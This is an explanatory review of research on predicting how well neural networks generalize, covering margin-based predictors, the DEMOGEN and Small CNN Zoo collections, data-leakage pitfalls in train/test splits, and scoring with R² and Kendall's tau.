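# Predicting how well neural networks generalize with trained predictors, and what such predictors explain

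## What is being predicted, and how a trained predictor is built and scored

Generalization is a model's performance on examples it was not trained on. A neural network that has only memorized its training photographs labels them correctly but fails on new ones. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to forecast generalization with a second, much smaller model. They train hundreds or thousands of networks, record properties of each, measure each one's accuracy on new examples, and fit a regression that predicts the accuracy from the properties. This trained predictor can then estimate another network's accuracy without running that network on a test set. Researchers hope such predictors will forecast accuracy with little computation and offer some clue to why networks generalize.

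### Training error, test error and the gap between them

One example is a neural network that classifies images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 photographs and keep 10,000 for testing. The network computes a class from a photograph's pixels using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps, over many passes through the 50,000 photographs, to reduce the network's mistakes. The choices people make before training, such as the number of layers or the size of each step (the learning rate), are called hyperparameters.

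The training error is the share of the 50,000 training photographs that the finished network misclassifies. The test error is the same share for the 10,000 test photographs, and test accuracy is one minus the test error. The test error estimates what Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call the true risk, which is the probability that the network misclassifies a new photograph from the same source. The true risk cannot be observed directly. This assumes that training photographs and new ones are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

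The generalization gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Rearranged, this gives the split that Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, use to divide the research field in two:

test error = training error + generalization gap

One line of work asks why training gets the first term so low, the other why the second term stays small.

Some trained predictors predict the generalization gap, and others predict test accuracy. An untrained network guesses at chance on both the training and test sets, so its gap is about zero and its accuracy is about 10% on a ten-class task. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a network is good. A predictor of test accuracy can do well just by detecting which networks trained badly, without any information about the gap. The two targets are equivalent only when every network in the collection fits its training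 data perfectly.

### Why generalization is a puzzle

Modern networks usually have many more weights than training examples, so they could memorize the answers one by one. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that ordinary networks can do this. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained standard architectures on the result, without changing the hyperparameters. Training took only somewhat longer than usual, even though the labels no longer had any relation to the images. The table gives their results without data augmentation or weight decay, two common safeguards against memorizing. Accuracies are in percent and gaps in percentage points.

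| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100.0 | 85.75 | 14.25 |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100.0 | 9.78 | 90.22 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | true | 100.0 | 76.07 | 23.93 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82 | 9.86 | 89.96 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | true | 100.0 | 50.51 | 49.49 |
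| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | random | 99.34 | 10.61 | 88.73 |

The same thing happened on ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, where chance is 0.1%. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of randomized labels.

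This is awkward for the classical theory, which ties the gap to the capacity of a model class, roughly the range of labelings that the class can fit. If the capacity is low, training error is a reliable guide to true risk for every function in the class. A network with a million weights has enormous capacity, and Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the subset of functions that its training algorithm can reach is not simple either. A simple subset would contain no function that fits noise, so training error on the random labels would have been high, but the networks fitted those labels.

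The two Inception networks in the table also share an architecture, size, optimizer and hyperparameters. Any number computed from those alone is the same for both networks, yet their gaps differ by 76 points. The difference must involve the data or the trained weights, which is a good reason to look inside trained networks for a predictor's features. The networks trained on true labels show a milder and more practical version of the problem. All three have perfect accuracy on the training set, but their test accuracies range from 51% to 86%.

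Theory does offer guarantees in the form of bounds, ceilings on the gap that hold with high probability. For a network with $p$ weights and $m$ training examples, Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, gives the standard form as

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; O\!\left(\sqrt{p/m}\right)$$

For the Inception network above, $\sqrt{1{,}649{,}402/50{,}000}$ is about 5.7, before any constants. A gap cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 5.7 rules nothing out. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer are already enough to make bounds of this family vacuous.

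Bounds that use the data do better. Dziugaite and Roy searched for a wide region of weight settings around the trained one in which training error stays low. On a two-class version of MNIST, this gave upper bounds of 16–22% on the test error of a randomized network, which draws new weights each time it is used. A bound from held-out data put the same error at around 3%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives error bounds below 100% for unmodified trained networks, whereas earlier bounds needed randomized, compressed or quantized versions. For language models, the standard bounds on the error rate are still often above 100%, according to *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026).

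A bound below 1 does not explain why networks generalize, and that question is still open. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory, but in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* they too write that networks generalize better than the classical approaches can guarantee or explain.

### The recipe for a trained predictor

Trained predictors come at the problem from the empirical side. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, set out the procedure most explicitly. With small changes it covers nearly all the work in this area:

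1. Pick a large number of hyperparameter settings and train a network with each. The settings have to vary enough that some networks turn out well and others badly.
2. Measure each network's accuracy on a test set. This number, or the gap that follows from it, is the target.
3. Compute a fixed list of features for each network. These may be summary statistics of the weights, the hyperparameters themselves, or margins, meaning the distances from training examples to the boundary where the network would change its answer.
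4. Divide the networks into two groups. On one group, fit a regressor that maps features to target with the smallest mean squared error.
5. Run the regressor on the other group and compare its output with the measured accuracies.

The regressor can be very simple. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, who were early to apply the approach to margins, used a linear formula,

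$$\hat g = a^{\top}\phi(\theta) + b$$

where $\theta$ is the list of features, $\phi$ either leaves each feature alone or takes its logarithm, and the regression chooses $a$ and $b$. Unterthiner and colleagues also tried boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Test labels enter the procedure at step 2, for the networks in the collection. A new network needs none, and that is where the saving lies.

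Most of the difficulty is in steps 4 and 5, because "networks left out of the fitting" can mean very different things. Researchers often train the same configuration several times with different random seeds, and the resulting networks are almost identical. Unterthiner and colleagues calculated that, in the collection of Jiang and colleagues, the gap has a variance of about 10⁻⁵ between networks that differ only in their seed and about 10⁻³ across all networks. If one copy is in the fitting group and another is in the scoring group, the regressor can predict the second copy's gap by matching it to the first. Unterthiner and colleagues therefore used one seed per configuration, and they used the scoring group only once, for the final model. Even without such copies, a random split gives both groups the same architecture, dataset and range of settings. A much harder test is to score the predictor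 on a held-out model family, meaning networks that differ in architecture, data or training recipe from everything in the fitting group.

A generalization measure, unlike a trained predictor, is a fixed formula that should rise or fall with the gap, such as $\sqrt{p/m}$ or the overall size (the norm) of the weights. Nothing in a measure is fitted to data, so its prediction is set in advance and can turn out wrong. Zhang and colleagues found a case where the norm fails, using kernel models, a simpler relative of neural networks. Preprocessing MNIST images with wavelets raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390, which should mean worse generalization, but it halved the test error. A trained predictor would have accommodated this result, because the regression chooses the sign and size of each coefficient to fit the collection. That flexibility is why trained predictors score so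 well on familiar networks, but it also makes a good score there weaker evidence than it appears. A measure can also serve as one of the features in step 3.

### Measuring accuracy on held-out data

The obvious rival to any predictor is the test set itself. Suppose a network is finished, and someone then draws $n$ fresh labeled examples and counts the mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far the count can mislead. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

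$$|\text{test error} - \text{true risk}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, $\ln(2/0.05)$ is 3.69, and the right-hand side is $\sqrt{3.69/20{,}000} = 0.0136$, or about 1.4 percentage points. With 1,000 examples it is 4.3 points. The bound does not depend on the number of weights in the network.

The same formula is not valid for the 50,000 training photographs, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a network that stays fixed while the examples vary, and training picks the weights to suit those examples. The formula would give a margin of 0.6 points, but the Inception network trained on random labels has a training error of zero and a true risk of about 90%. As Nagarajan explains, the inequality ensures that only a few samples are misleading for any one network. It doesn't identify those samples, and the network's own training set may well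 be among them.

The targets in step 2 of the recipe are also held-out estimates, so they have errors too. For the guarantee to cover 30,000 networks at once, all measured on the same 10,000 images, one has to divide $\delta$ by 30,000, which increases the margin from 1.4 to 2.6 points. This hardly matters in a collection whose accuracies range from 10% to 90%, but if the networks are all good and within two or three points of each other, errors in the targets could obscure the differences that the predictor is supposed to find.

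### Scoring: R² and Kendall's τ

Two scores recur throughout this literature. R² compares the predictor with the dullest possible rival, which assigns every network the average accuracy of the group:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (\hat y_j - y_j)^2}{\sum_j (y_j - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_j$ is the true accuracy of network $j$, $\hat y_j$ is its predicted accuracy, and $\bar y$ is the mean true accuracy. R² is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the predictor always predicts $\bar y$. On networks that weren't used to fit the predictor, R² can be negative, with no lower limit.

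Kendall's τ measures only how well a predictor orders networks. A pair of networks is in the right order if the predictor puts the better one first. τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking, through 0 for an unrelated one, to 1 for a perfect one.

τ and R² can disagree about which predictions are better. Suppose four networks have true accuracies of 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and predicted accuracies of 60, 70, 80 and 90%. All six pairs are in the right order, so τ = 1. But each prediction is 20 points too high, so the squared errors add up to 1,600. The squared distances of the true accuracies from their mean of 55 add up to 500, so R² = 1 − 1,600/500 = −2.2. If the predictions are instead 40, 60, 50 and 70%, the two middle networks are in the wrong order. With five pairs right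 and one wrong, τ falls to (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, but R² rises to 0.6.

When Unterthiner and colleagues applied a predictor to networks trained on a different image dataset from the one used for its own training networks, its predicted accuracies were off, but it still ranked the networks largely correctly. They attributed the errors to the difference in difficulty between datasets. Most of their MNIST networks had accuracies above 60%, while their best network for grayscale CIFAR-10 reached about 55%. Such errors are tolerable when picking the best of several networks, but not when checking whether a network is 95% accurate.

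R² also depends on how spread out the collection is. If every prediction is off by one point, R² is 0.99 for the four networks above but 0.2 for four networks at 90, 91, 92 and 93%. Researchers who build collections for this purpose deliberately widen the spread. Jiang and colleagues did so by corrupting a fifth of the labels for some networks and limiting the performance of others with heavy weight decay. An R² from such a collection does not apply to the narrower range of networks that people would consider using.

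### Why anyone wants a predictor when a test set exists

Unterthiner and colleagues concede that held-out accuracy would be a very strong baseline for their task. They ignore it mainly because prediction is only an indirect goal for them, and they want to learn about training and generalization from the structure of the weights. They also note that computing some weight statistics takes less computation than running a network over a dataset, and that an early forecast could let someone stop a hopeless training run. Nagarajan adds that labeled examples are expensive, and that anyone who has more of them would rather train on them. Jiang and colleagues hoped that a good predictor would suggest new training objectives.

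Ten thousand labeled images are enough to estimate a network's accuracy to within 1.4 points. Building a trained predictor takes more work, because someone must first train many networks and measure each one on a test set. This weakens the practical case for trained predictors, which are worth the effort only if they also work on networks unlike the ones they were built from.

The argument that trained predictors provide insight faces a different objection. Nagarajan argues that a held-out estimate can be very accurate and still explain nothing, and the same could be true of a regression. It may have picked up traces of the training settings that happened to work in one collection of networks, without capturing what makes a network generalize.

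## Predicting the generalization gap from margins on the training data

A margin is the distance from a training example to the decision boundary. Jiang (2019) notes in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks* that margins are closely related to generalization in support vector machines, which are simpler classifiers with a flat boundary. Intuitively, a new photograph resembles some of the training photographs without matching them, so it is more likely to fall on the correct side of the boundary if those photographs lie far from it. Jiang and colleagues applied this idea by training a predictor on margins measured inside several hundred networks.

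### From one photograph to twenty features

An image classification network gives each class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. The boundary between two classes is the set of inputs for which their logits are equal. The distance from an input to this boundary has an exact formula for a support vector machine, but a deep network's boundary is curved and the exact distance is intractable to compute. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a first-order approximation.

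They applied it to hidden layers as well as to the pixels. The layers before a given hidden layer turn the photograph into a list of activations, and the layers after it classify that list. A list of activations therefore has a distance to the boundary too:

$$d(x^l) = \frac{f_i(x^l) - f_j(x^l)}{\lVert \nabla_{x^l} f_i(x^l) - \nabla_{x^l} f_j(x^l) \rVert_2}$$

Here $x^l$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ (the pixels, if $l=0$), $f_i$ is the logit of the true class, and $f_j$ is the highest logit among the other classes. The numerator is the true class's lead, $f_i - f_j$, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which that lead can change as the activations move. Dividing the lead by the rate gives the distance the activations must move for the lead to reach zero, if the rate stays constant.

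The result depends on the scale of the layer. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers alone and set negative ones to zero. In such a network, one could multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10. The network would classify every photograph as before, but distances at that layer would be ten times as large. To remove this effect, Jiang and colleagues computed the variance of each activation over the training set, added the variances to get the total variation $\nu$, and divided by its square root:

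$$\hat d(x^l) = \frac{d(x^l)}{\sqrt{\nu(x^l)}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 2, the gradient norm is 4 and the total variation is 25. The distance is 2/4 = 0.5, and dividing it by the square root of the total variation gives a normalized margin of 0.5/5 = 0.1. Rescaling the layer by 10 leaves the logit difference at 2 but makes the activations ten times as large. A step of a given length then has a tenth of its former effect, so the gradient norm falls to 0.4 and the distance grows to 5. The variances grow by a factor of 100, so the total variation becomes 2,500 and its square root 50. The normalized margin is 5/50, which is still 0.1.

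Each layer now has one margin per training photograph. Jiang and colleagues dropped the misclassified photographs, whose margins are negative and have no logarithm. They summarized the rest with the five statistics of a box plot: the lower quartile, the median, the upper quartile and two fences, which mark the ends of the distribution excluding outliers. They did this at the pixels and at three evenly spaced hidden layers, so a network of any depth yields 20 numbers, called its margin signature. A linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers predicts the gap. Adding or subtracting logarithms corresponds to multiplying or dividing the statistics, so the prediction depends on their products and ratios.

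Three of their networks illustrate the information available to the regression. All three had training accuracy close to 100%, but their test accuracies were 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. The networks with better test accuracy had larger hidden-layer margins, but the pixel margins were slightly smaller in the best network than in the worst.

### The DEMOGEN collection and its scores

Jiang and colleagues released their 756 networks as DEMOGEN, short for Deep Model Generalization. Other researchers have since tested predictors on them, including predictors that use only the weights. The collection has three parts. One contains nine-layer convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the image, trained on CIFAR-10. The other two contain ResNets, 32-layer convolutional networks with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. One set of ResNets was trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on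 CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Within each part, the networks differ in width, weight decay, data augmentation, type of normalization layer, and either dropout (the CNNs) or learning rate (the ResNets).

| Collection | Networks | Distinct configurations | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Cross-validated R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 108 | 60–90.5 | 1–35 | 0.90 |
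| ResNets, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 72 | 83–93.5 | 6–13.5 | 0.81 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 108 | 12–73 | 1–75 | 0.96 |

For the last column, Jiang and colleagues fitted the regression on nine tenths of a collection, scored it on the remaining tenth, and averaged over ten such splits. R² is highest where the gaps vary most and lowest for the CIFAR-10 ResNets, whose gaps all lie within 7.5 points of each other. Jiang and colleagues suspected that this collection was not diverse enough.

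They then changed or removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives the cross-validated R² for each version.

| Features | CNNs, CIFAR-10 | ResNets, CIFAR-10 | ResNets, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full signature | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| No division by total variation | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| No logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Five moments instead of quartiles and fences | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
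| Best 4 of the 20 statistics | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Best single layer, five statistics | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Best single statistic, four layers | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Pixels only, five statistics | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Dividing by total variation helps less than the rescaling argument might suggest, perhaps because ordinary training rarely produces layers with such uneven scales. Using margins from several layers helps a lot for the CIFAR-10 ResNets but very little for the CIFAR-100 ResNets, where the first of the three hidden layers is almost enough by itself.

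As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues used the margins from a 2017 generalization bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which are taken only at the output and divided by a measure of the size of the weights. Summarized by the same five statistics, these margins gave an R² of 0.70 on the CNNs. The signature scored 0.88 with just its best four statistics, so its advantage doesn't come only from having more features. Two older margin measures had a negative R² in cross-validation on all three collections.

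How well margins predict also depends on the target. In another version, Jiang and colleagues kept the misclassified photographs and did not take logarithms. On the CIFAR-10 ResNets, this version predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.96 but the generalization gap with an R² of only 0.61, likely because the negative margins of misclassified photographs show which networks failed to fit their training data.

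Jiang and colleagues also fitted regressions to several collections of networks combined. R² was 0.88 for both architectures together on CIFAR-10, 0.95 for the ResNets on both datasets together, and 0.93 for all 756 networks. They found it surprising that a single set of coefficients could work for all of them. But they fitted each regression to every kind of network it was scored on, so none was tested on a held-out model family.

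### Copies of the same network on both sides of the split

Unterthiner and colleagues' objection about repeated seeds applies directly to these scores. Jiang and colleagues trained every CNN configuration twice and every ResNet configuration three times. According to Unterthiner and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues did not keep the copies together when they split the networks. In a random split into ten parts, a held-out CNN's copy is in the fitting group about 90% of the time, and a held-out ResNet has at least one of its two copies there about 99% of the time.

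Suppose a predictor ignored margins and simply reported the gap of the copy it had already seen. Its expected squared error would be twice the variance between copies. With the variances that Unterthiner and colleagues calculated (10⁻⁵ between copies, 10⁻³ overall), its R² would be about

$$1 - \frac{2 \times 10^{-5}}{10^{-3}} = 0.98$$

This is higher than any score in the tables above. A linear formula with 21 adjustable numbers can't memorize 72 or 108 separate configurations, so the leak can't help it that much. But its coefficients can still adjust to the peculiarities of these configurations, and the formula is then scored on the same ones. The cross-validated R² therefore reflects how well the formula fits these configurations more than how well it would predict a new one. Unterthiner and colleagues call the leak a possible shortcut, and their variances don't show how much it raised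 the scores.

### Thirteen thousand networks on spirals

In *Towards Task and Architecture-Independent Generalization Gap Predictors*, Yak, Gonzalvo and Mazzawi (2019) replaced photographs with a toy problem in which a network must tell red points from blue ones on two interleaved spirals. They made 27 versions, with one to three loops, three levels of noise, and 50, 100 or 200 training points, and generated each version from five random seeds. On each of the resulting 135 datasets, they trained 100 configurations of small, fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers. This gave 13,500 networks, minus those whose training diverged. Because the data were synthetic, they could measure each network's test accuracy on a million new points.

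Their signature was close to the earlier one. It used five percentiles per layer and kept misclassified points, but limited the influence of any one margin. They tried three regressors. A linear model and a small feedforward network received the percentiles summed over the layers. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, received the percentiles layer by layer. The table gives R² for predicting the gap.

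| Networks left out of the fitting | Linear | Feedforward | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One predictor per dataset version* | | | |
| New data seed | 0.956 | 0.965 | 0.959 |
| Unseen hyperparameters | 0.956 | 0.964 | 0.945 |
| *One predictor for all versions* | | | |
| New data seed | 0.390 | 0.502 | 0.584 |
| Unseen hyperparameters | 0.384 | 0.487 | 0.527 |
| Unseen datasets | 0.338 | 0.464 | 0.555 |

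Unterthiner and colleagues suspected a similar leak in the splits by data seed. Their suspicion was reasonable, because a network in the scoring group can have up to four near-copies in the fitting group, with the same hyperparameters but trained on a different sample of the same spiral. Splitting by hyperparameters removes these near-copies, because no configuration appears in both groups. With one predictor per dataset version, R² then stays at 0.956 for the linear model and falls by 0.001 for the feedforward network and 0.014 for the recurrent one. So near-copies do not explain the high scores on spirals, and margins do predict the gaps of new configurations there. That makes a similar result for DEMOGEN more plausible but doesn't establish it, since the two collections differ in size, data and architecture. The unseen configurations also came from the same set of widths, depths and learning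 rates as the others.

Changing the data reduced prediction accuracy far more than changing the hyperparameters did. When Yak and colleagues fitted one predictor to all 27 versions of the data, the best R² fell from 0.965 to 0.584, and the average error rose from 1.8 points to almost 6. They had expected this task to be harder. Loosely coiled spirals leave more room between the colours, so networks trained on them tend to have large pixel margins whatever their generalization gap. The same margin can therefore correspond to different gaps on different datasets, and the predictor has to distinguish these cases.

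The R² on unseen datasets was 0.555, but every held-out dataset was still a two-colour spiral with one to three loops, and the same 100 configurations appeared on both sides of the split. No split held out data and hyperparameters together. Predicting test accuracy instead of the gap raised this R² to 0.802, but only because accuracy varied more than the gap did. The average error rose from 5.6 to 6.6 points.

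### Tests on other collections

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) repeated the regression on eight other collections of networks, released by the organizers of a 2020 contest. All of these networks reach a training accuracy of at least about 99%, so a predictor gains nothing by detecting failed training. Mouton used margins from up to three hidden layers, fitted the regression on two thirds of each collection, scored it on the rest, and averaged the scores over 15 splits.

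| Collection | Networks | Test accuracy (%) | R², five statistics per layer | R², two statistics per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 96 | 66.8–86.3 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Network in Network, SVHN | 54 | 70.3–95.1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, batch normalization | 96 | 53.9–67.9 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, no batch normalization | 64 | 25.3–66.7 | −0.85 | 0.63 |
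| Network in Network, Oxford Flowers | 96 | 58.4–73.9 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Network in Network, Oxford Pets | 48 | 44.8–51.8 | −0.27 | 0.38 |
| VGG-like, Fashion-MNIST | 64 | 90.4–93.6 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Network in Network, augmented CIFAR-10 | 32 | 84.4–93.1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The original success holds on three collections but not on the others. The two CINIC-10 collections use identical data and nearly the same architecture, and differ mainly in batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training. The regression scored 0.93 on the collection with batch normalization and −0.85 on the one without it.

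Some of the failures are due to overfitting. On the smallest collection, Mouton had only 21 networks to fit and, with the pixel layer added, 20 features, and the R² was −2,215. For the last column of the table, Mouton kept only the upper quartile and the upper fence of each layer, which fixed the problem on several collections. The results in that column are slightly optimistic, because Mouton chose those two statistics after looking at the coefficients of regressions fitted on the same collections.

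Results on Oxford Pets and Fashion-MNIST stayed poor, which Mouton attributes to their narrow ranges of test accuracy, 7 and 3.2 percentage points. A narrow range can lower R², but that can't be the whole reason. Mouton also ranked the networks by their average margin in the first hidden layer, without regression, and on Fashion-MNIST the ranking was no better than chance (Kendall's τ = −0.06).

Without a regression to weight the layers, the user has to choose one. On average over the eight collections, the first hidden layer did best, with a τ of 0.51, against 0.35 for the last hidden layer and 0.24 for the pixels. But which hidden layer did better varied between collections. On CINIC-10 with batch normalization, τ was 0.80 for the first and 0.11 for the last, while on the VGG-like CIFAR-10 networks it was 0.58 for the first and 0.83 for the last. Mouton found no way to know in advance which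 layer would work.

Measuring the distance to the boundary more accurately barely improved the predictions. Mouton compared the first-order distance formula with DeepFool, which approaches the boundary in repeated small steps, and found the formula accurate only for examples with small margins. Replacing it with DeepFool raised the average τ for the first hidden layer only from 0.51 to 0.53.

Dividing by total variation may introduce a new problem. When Mouton trained networks of increasing width on MNIST, the normalized hidden margins shrank, although pixel margins increased. Most of the decline disappeared without the normalization. Total variation is a sum over all the units in a layer, so it can grow simply because the layer is wider. Dividing by it corrects for a layer's scale but does not make layers of different widths comparable.

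On DEMOGEN, a method that ignores margins predicted generalization better than the margin signature. In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained a generative adversarial network, a model that produces artificial images, on the classifiers' training images. They then measured each classifier's accuracy on the artificial images. A straight line fitted to this accuracy gave cross-validated R² values of about 0.99 on the CNNs, 0.92 on the CIFAR-10 ResNets and 0.99 on the CIFAR-100 ResNets, against 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96 for margins. Used directly as the prediction, without any fitting, the accuracy still scored between 0.93 and 0.995. The artificial images serve as a substitute test set, so a method can evidently reach a very high R² on DEMOGEN without explaining what makes a network generalize.

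Simon de Kergunic, Abecidan and colleagues (2025), in *Maximiser la marge pour une détection robuste des photomontages*, tested whether margins predict a different kind of gap in networks that detect doctored photographs. This gap is the accuracy lost when someone sharpens, denoises or compresses the test images, so that they no longer come from the same source as the training images. The researchers trained 200 variants of one architecture, kept the 138 that reached 75% accuracy on unprocessed images, and tested each on 20 kinds of processing. Detectors with larger hidden margins on the training data generally lost less accuracy. This relation was clear at the first and last layers but absent in the layers between them. The paper presents it as curves, without an R² or a rank correlation, so its strength is hard to compare with the other results.

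### What the coefficients say about mechanism

In the tables that Jiang and colleagues published, 12 of the 20 regression coefficients are positive for the CNNs, 10 for the CIFAR-10 ResNets and 8 for the CIFAR-100 ResNets. The coefficients should be negative if large margins caused small gaps in any simple way, since a larger margin would then mean a smaller predicted gap. If all 20 statistics grew by 10%, the predicted gap would fall by about 0.8 points for the CNNs and rise by about 3.6 points for the CIFAR-10 ResNets.

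The second figure is not evidence that large margins do harm. The quartiles and fences of a distribution rise and fall together, so in a regression a large positive coefficient can offset a large negative one with almost no change in fit. At the first hidden layer of the CIFAR-100 ResNets, the coefficients are 4.66 for the lower quartile, −14.3 for the upper quartile and 9.95 for the upper fence. The regression's predictions there depend mostly on the shape of the distribution, and the signs of individual coefficients have little meaning.

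The size of a coefficient is no better as a guide to importance. When Jiang and colleagues tested each statistic on its own, the lower fence had the strongest relation to the gap at all four layers of the CNNs, yet it has the smallest coefficient at all four. The part of the distribution that matters also differs between collections. The lower fence describes the photographs closest to the boundary, which are the important ones in classical margin theory. For the CIFAR-100 ResNets, the strongest single statistic was the upper fence at the first hidden layer, which describes photographs far from the boundary. In Mouton's regressions, too, most of the weight fell on the upper quartile and the upper fence.

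The ablations suggest only that, on these collections, hidden layers hold information about the gap that the pixels and the output lack. This information is spread over the whole distribution of margins. Jiang and colleagues say they do not claim that their formula is the true relation. They write that margin distributions "may contain important information about how deep models generalize", and leave open what that information is.

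One candidate answer concerns direction. *Neural Expansion*, a 2026 theoretical paper, studies how far one can move from a training example in a chosen direction, a distance it calls the generalization interval. It proves that, under a linear approximation, a larger output margin implies a larger interval. The theorem covers one direction at a time and doesn't identify which directions matter for new photographs.

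The nearest boundary point to a photograph usually differs from it by a change too faint to see, in a direction in which real photographs hardly vary. Mouton tested the idea that distances in such directions have little to do with performance on new photographs. Mouton searched for the boundary only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most, and called the resulting distance the constrained margin. Over the eight collections, the average constrained margin ranked networks with a τ of 0.66, against 0.19 for ordinary pixel margins measured by the same method. On the four collections that Mouton had not used in developing the measure, τ averaged 0.68, against 0.40 for the first hidden layer. Directions in which the images vary less gave worse rankings, as expected.

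This is better evidence about mechanism than the regression coefficients, because the constrained margin is a fixed formula that could have failed. It did fail on CINIC-10 without batch normalization, where τ was 0.22. Among the VGG-like CIFAR-10 networks, the relation between constrained margin and test accuracy was also different for networks with two convolutional layers than for networks with six.

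## Predicting accuracy from simple statistics of the weights

Measuring margins requires running the network on the training set and approximating distances to the decision boundary. Unterthiner and colleagues needed neither step, because they predicted a network's test accuracy from its weights alone. Their best predictors used only 56 summary numbers per network, such as the mean and median of the weights in each layer.

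### The Small CNN Zoo

The collection built for this experiment, the Small CNN Zoo, contains 119,981 networks with the same architecture. Each network has three convolutional layers with 16 filters each. The network averages the output of each filter in the third layer over the image, and a final layer turns these 16 averages into ten class scores. Each network has only 4,970 weights, few enough for a regressor to take all of them as input. About 30,000 networks were trained on each of four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), and grayscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

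Unterthiner and colleagues chose each network's hyperparameters at random. The optimizer was SGD, Adam or RMSProp, the last two of which adapt the step size for each weight. The learning rate ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05, and some networks trained on only a tenth of the training examples. Weight decay, dropout, the activation function and the distribution of the starting weights also varied. Every network trained for 86 epochs (passes over its training data), whether or not it had converged, because the researchers wanted to study networks in general, not only successful ones.

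Many networks failed to learn the task. On three of the datasets, test accuracies clustered around 10%, the score for random guessing. On SVHN they clustered around 19%, the share of the largest class, so many of those networks seem to predict the same class for every image. The best accuracies were 56% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on SVHN, far below what larger networks achieve. The networks also hardly overfit, since training and test accuracy were almost equal across the collection, even for networks trained on a tenth of the examples.

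### Features and regressors

Each unit in a network adds a constant, called a bias, to its weighted sum. Unterthiner and colleagues separated each layer's biases from its other weights and computed seven statistics for each group: the mean, variance, minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum. The networks had four layers, so this gave 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 features.

They tried three regressors. The simplest was a logit-linear model,

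$$\hat y = \sigma(\theta^{\top} w + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ is the list of features and $\sigma$ keeps the predicted accuracy between 0 and 1. The others were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones, and a fully connected neural network. For each dataset, 15,000 networks went into the fitting group and the rest into the scoring group. The researchers tried 1,000 settings of each regressor for every set of features, and chose among them by cross-validation within the fitting group.

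### Accuracy on familiar networks

The table gives R² on the scoring group for the boosted trees, which did best overall.

| Features | Number | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of every layer | 56 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| Statistics of first and last layers | 28 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Statistics of last layer | 14 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
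| Statistics of all weights pooled | 7 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| All weights | 4,970 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Weights of last layer | 170 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| Hyperparameters | 7 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Learning rate alone | 1 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.034 |

Together, these R² values and the squared errors that Unterthiner and colleagues report imply a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points on MNIST and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10. R² is higher on MNIST only because accuracies vary much more there.

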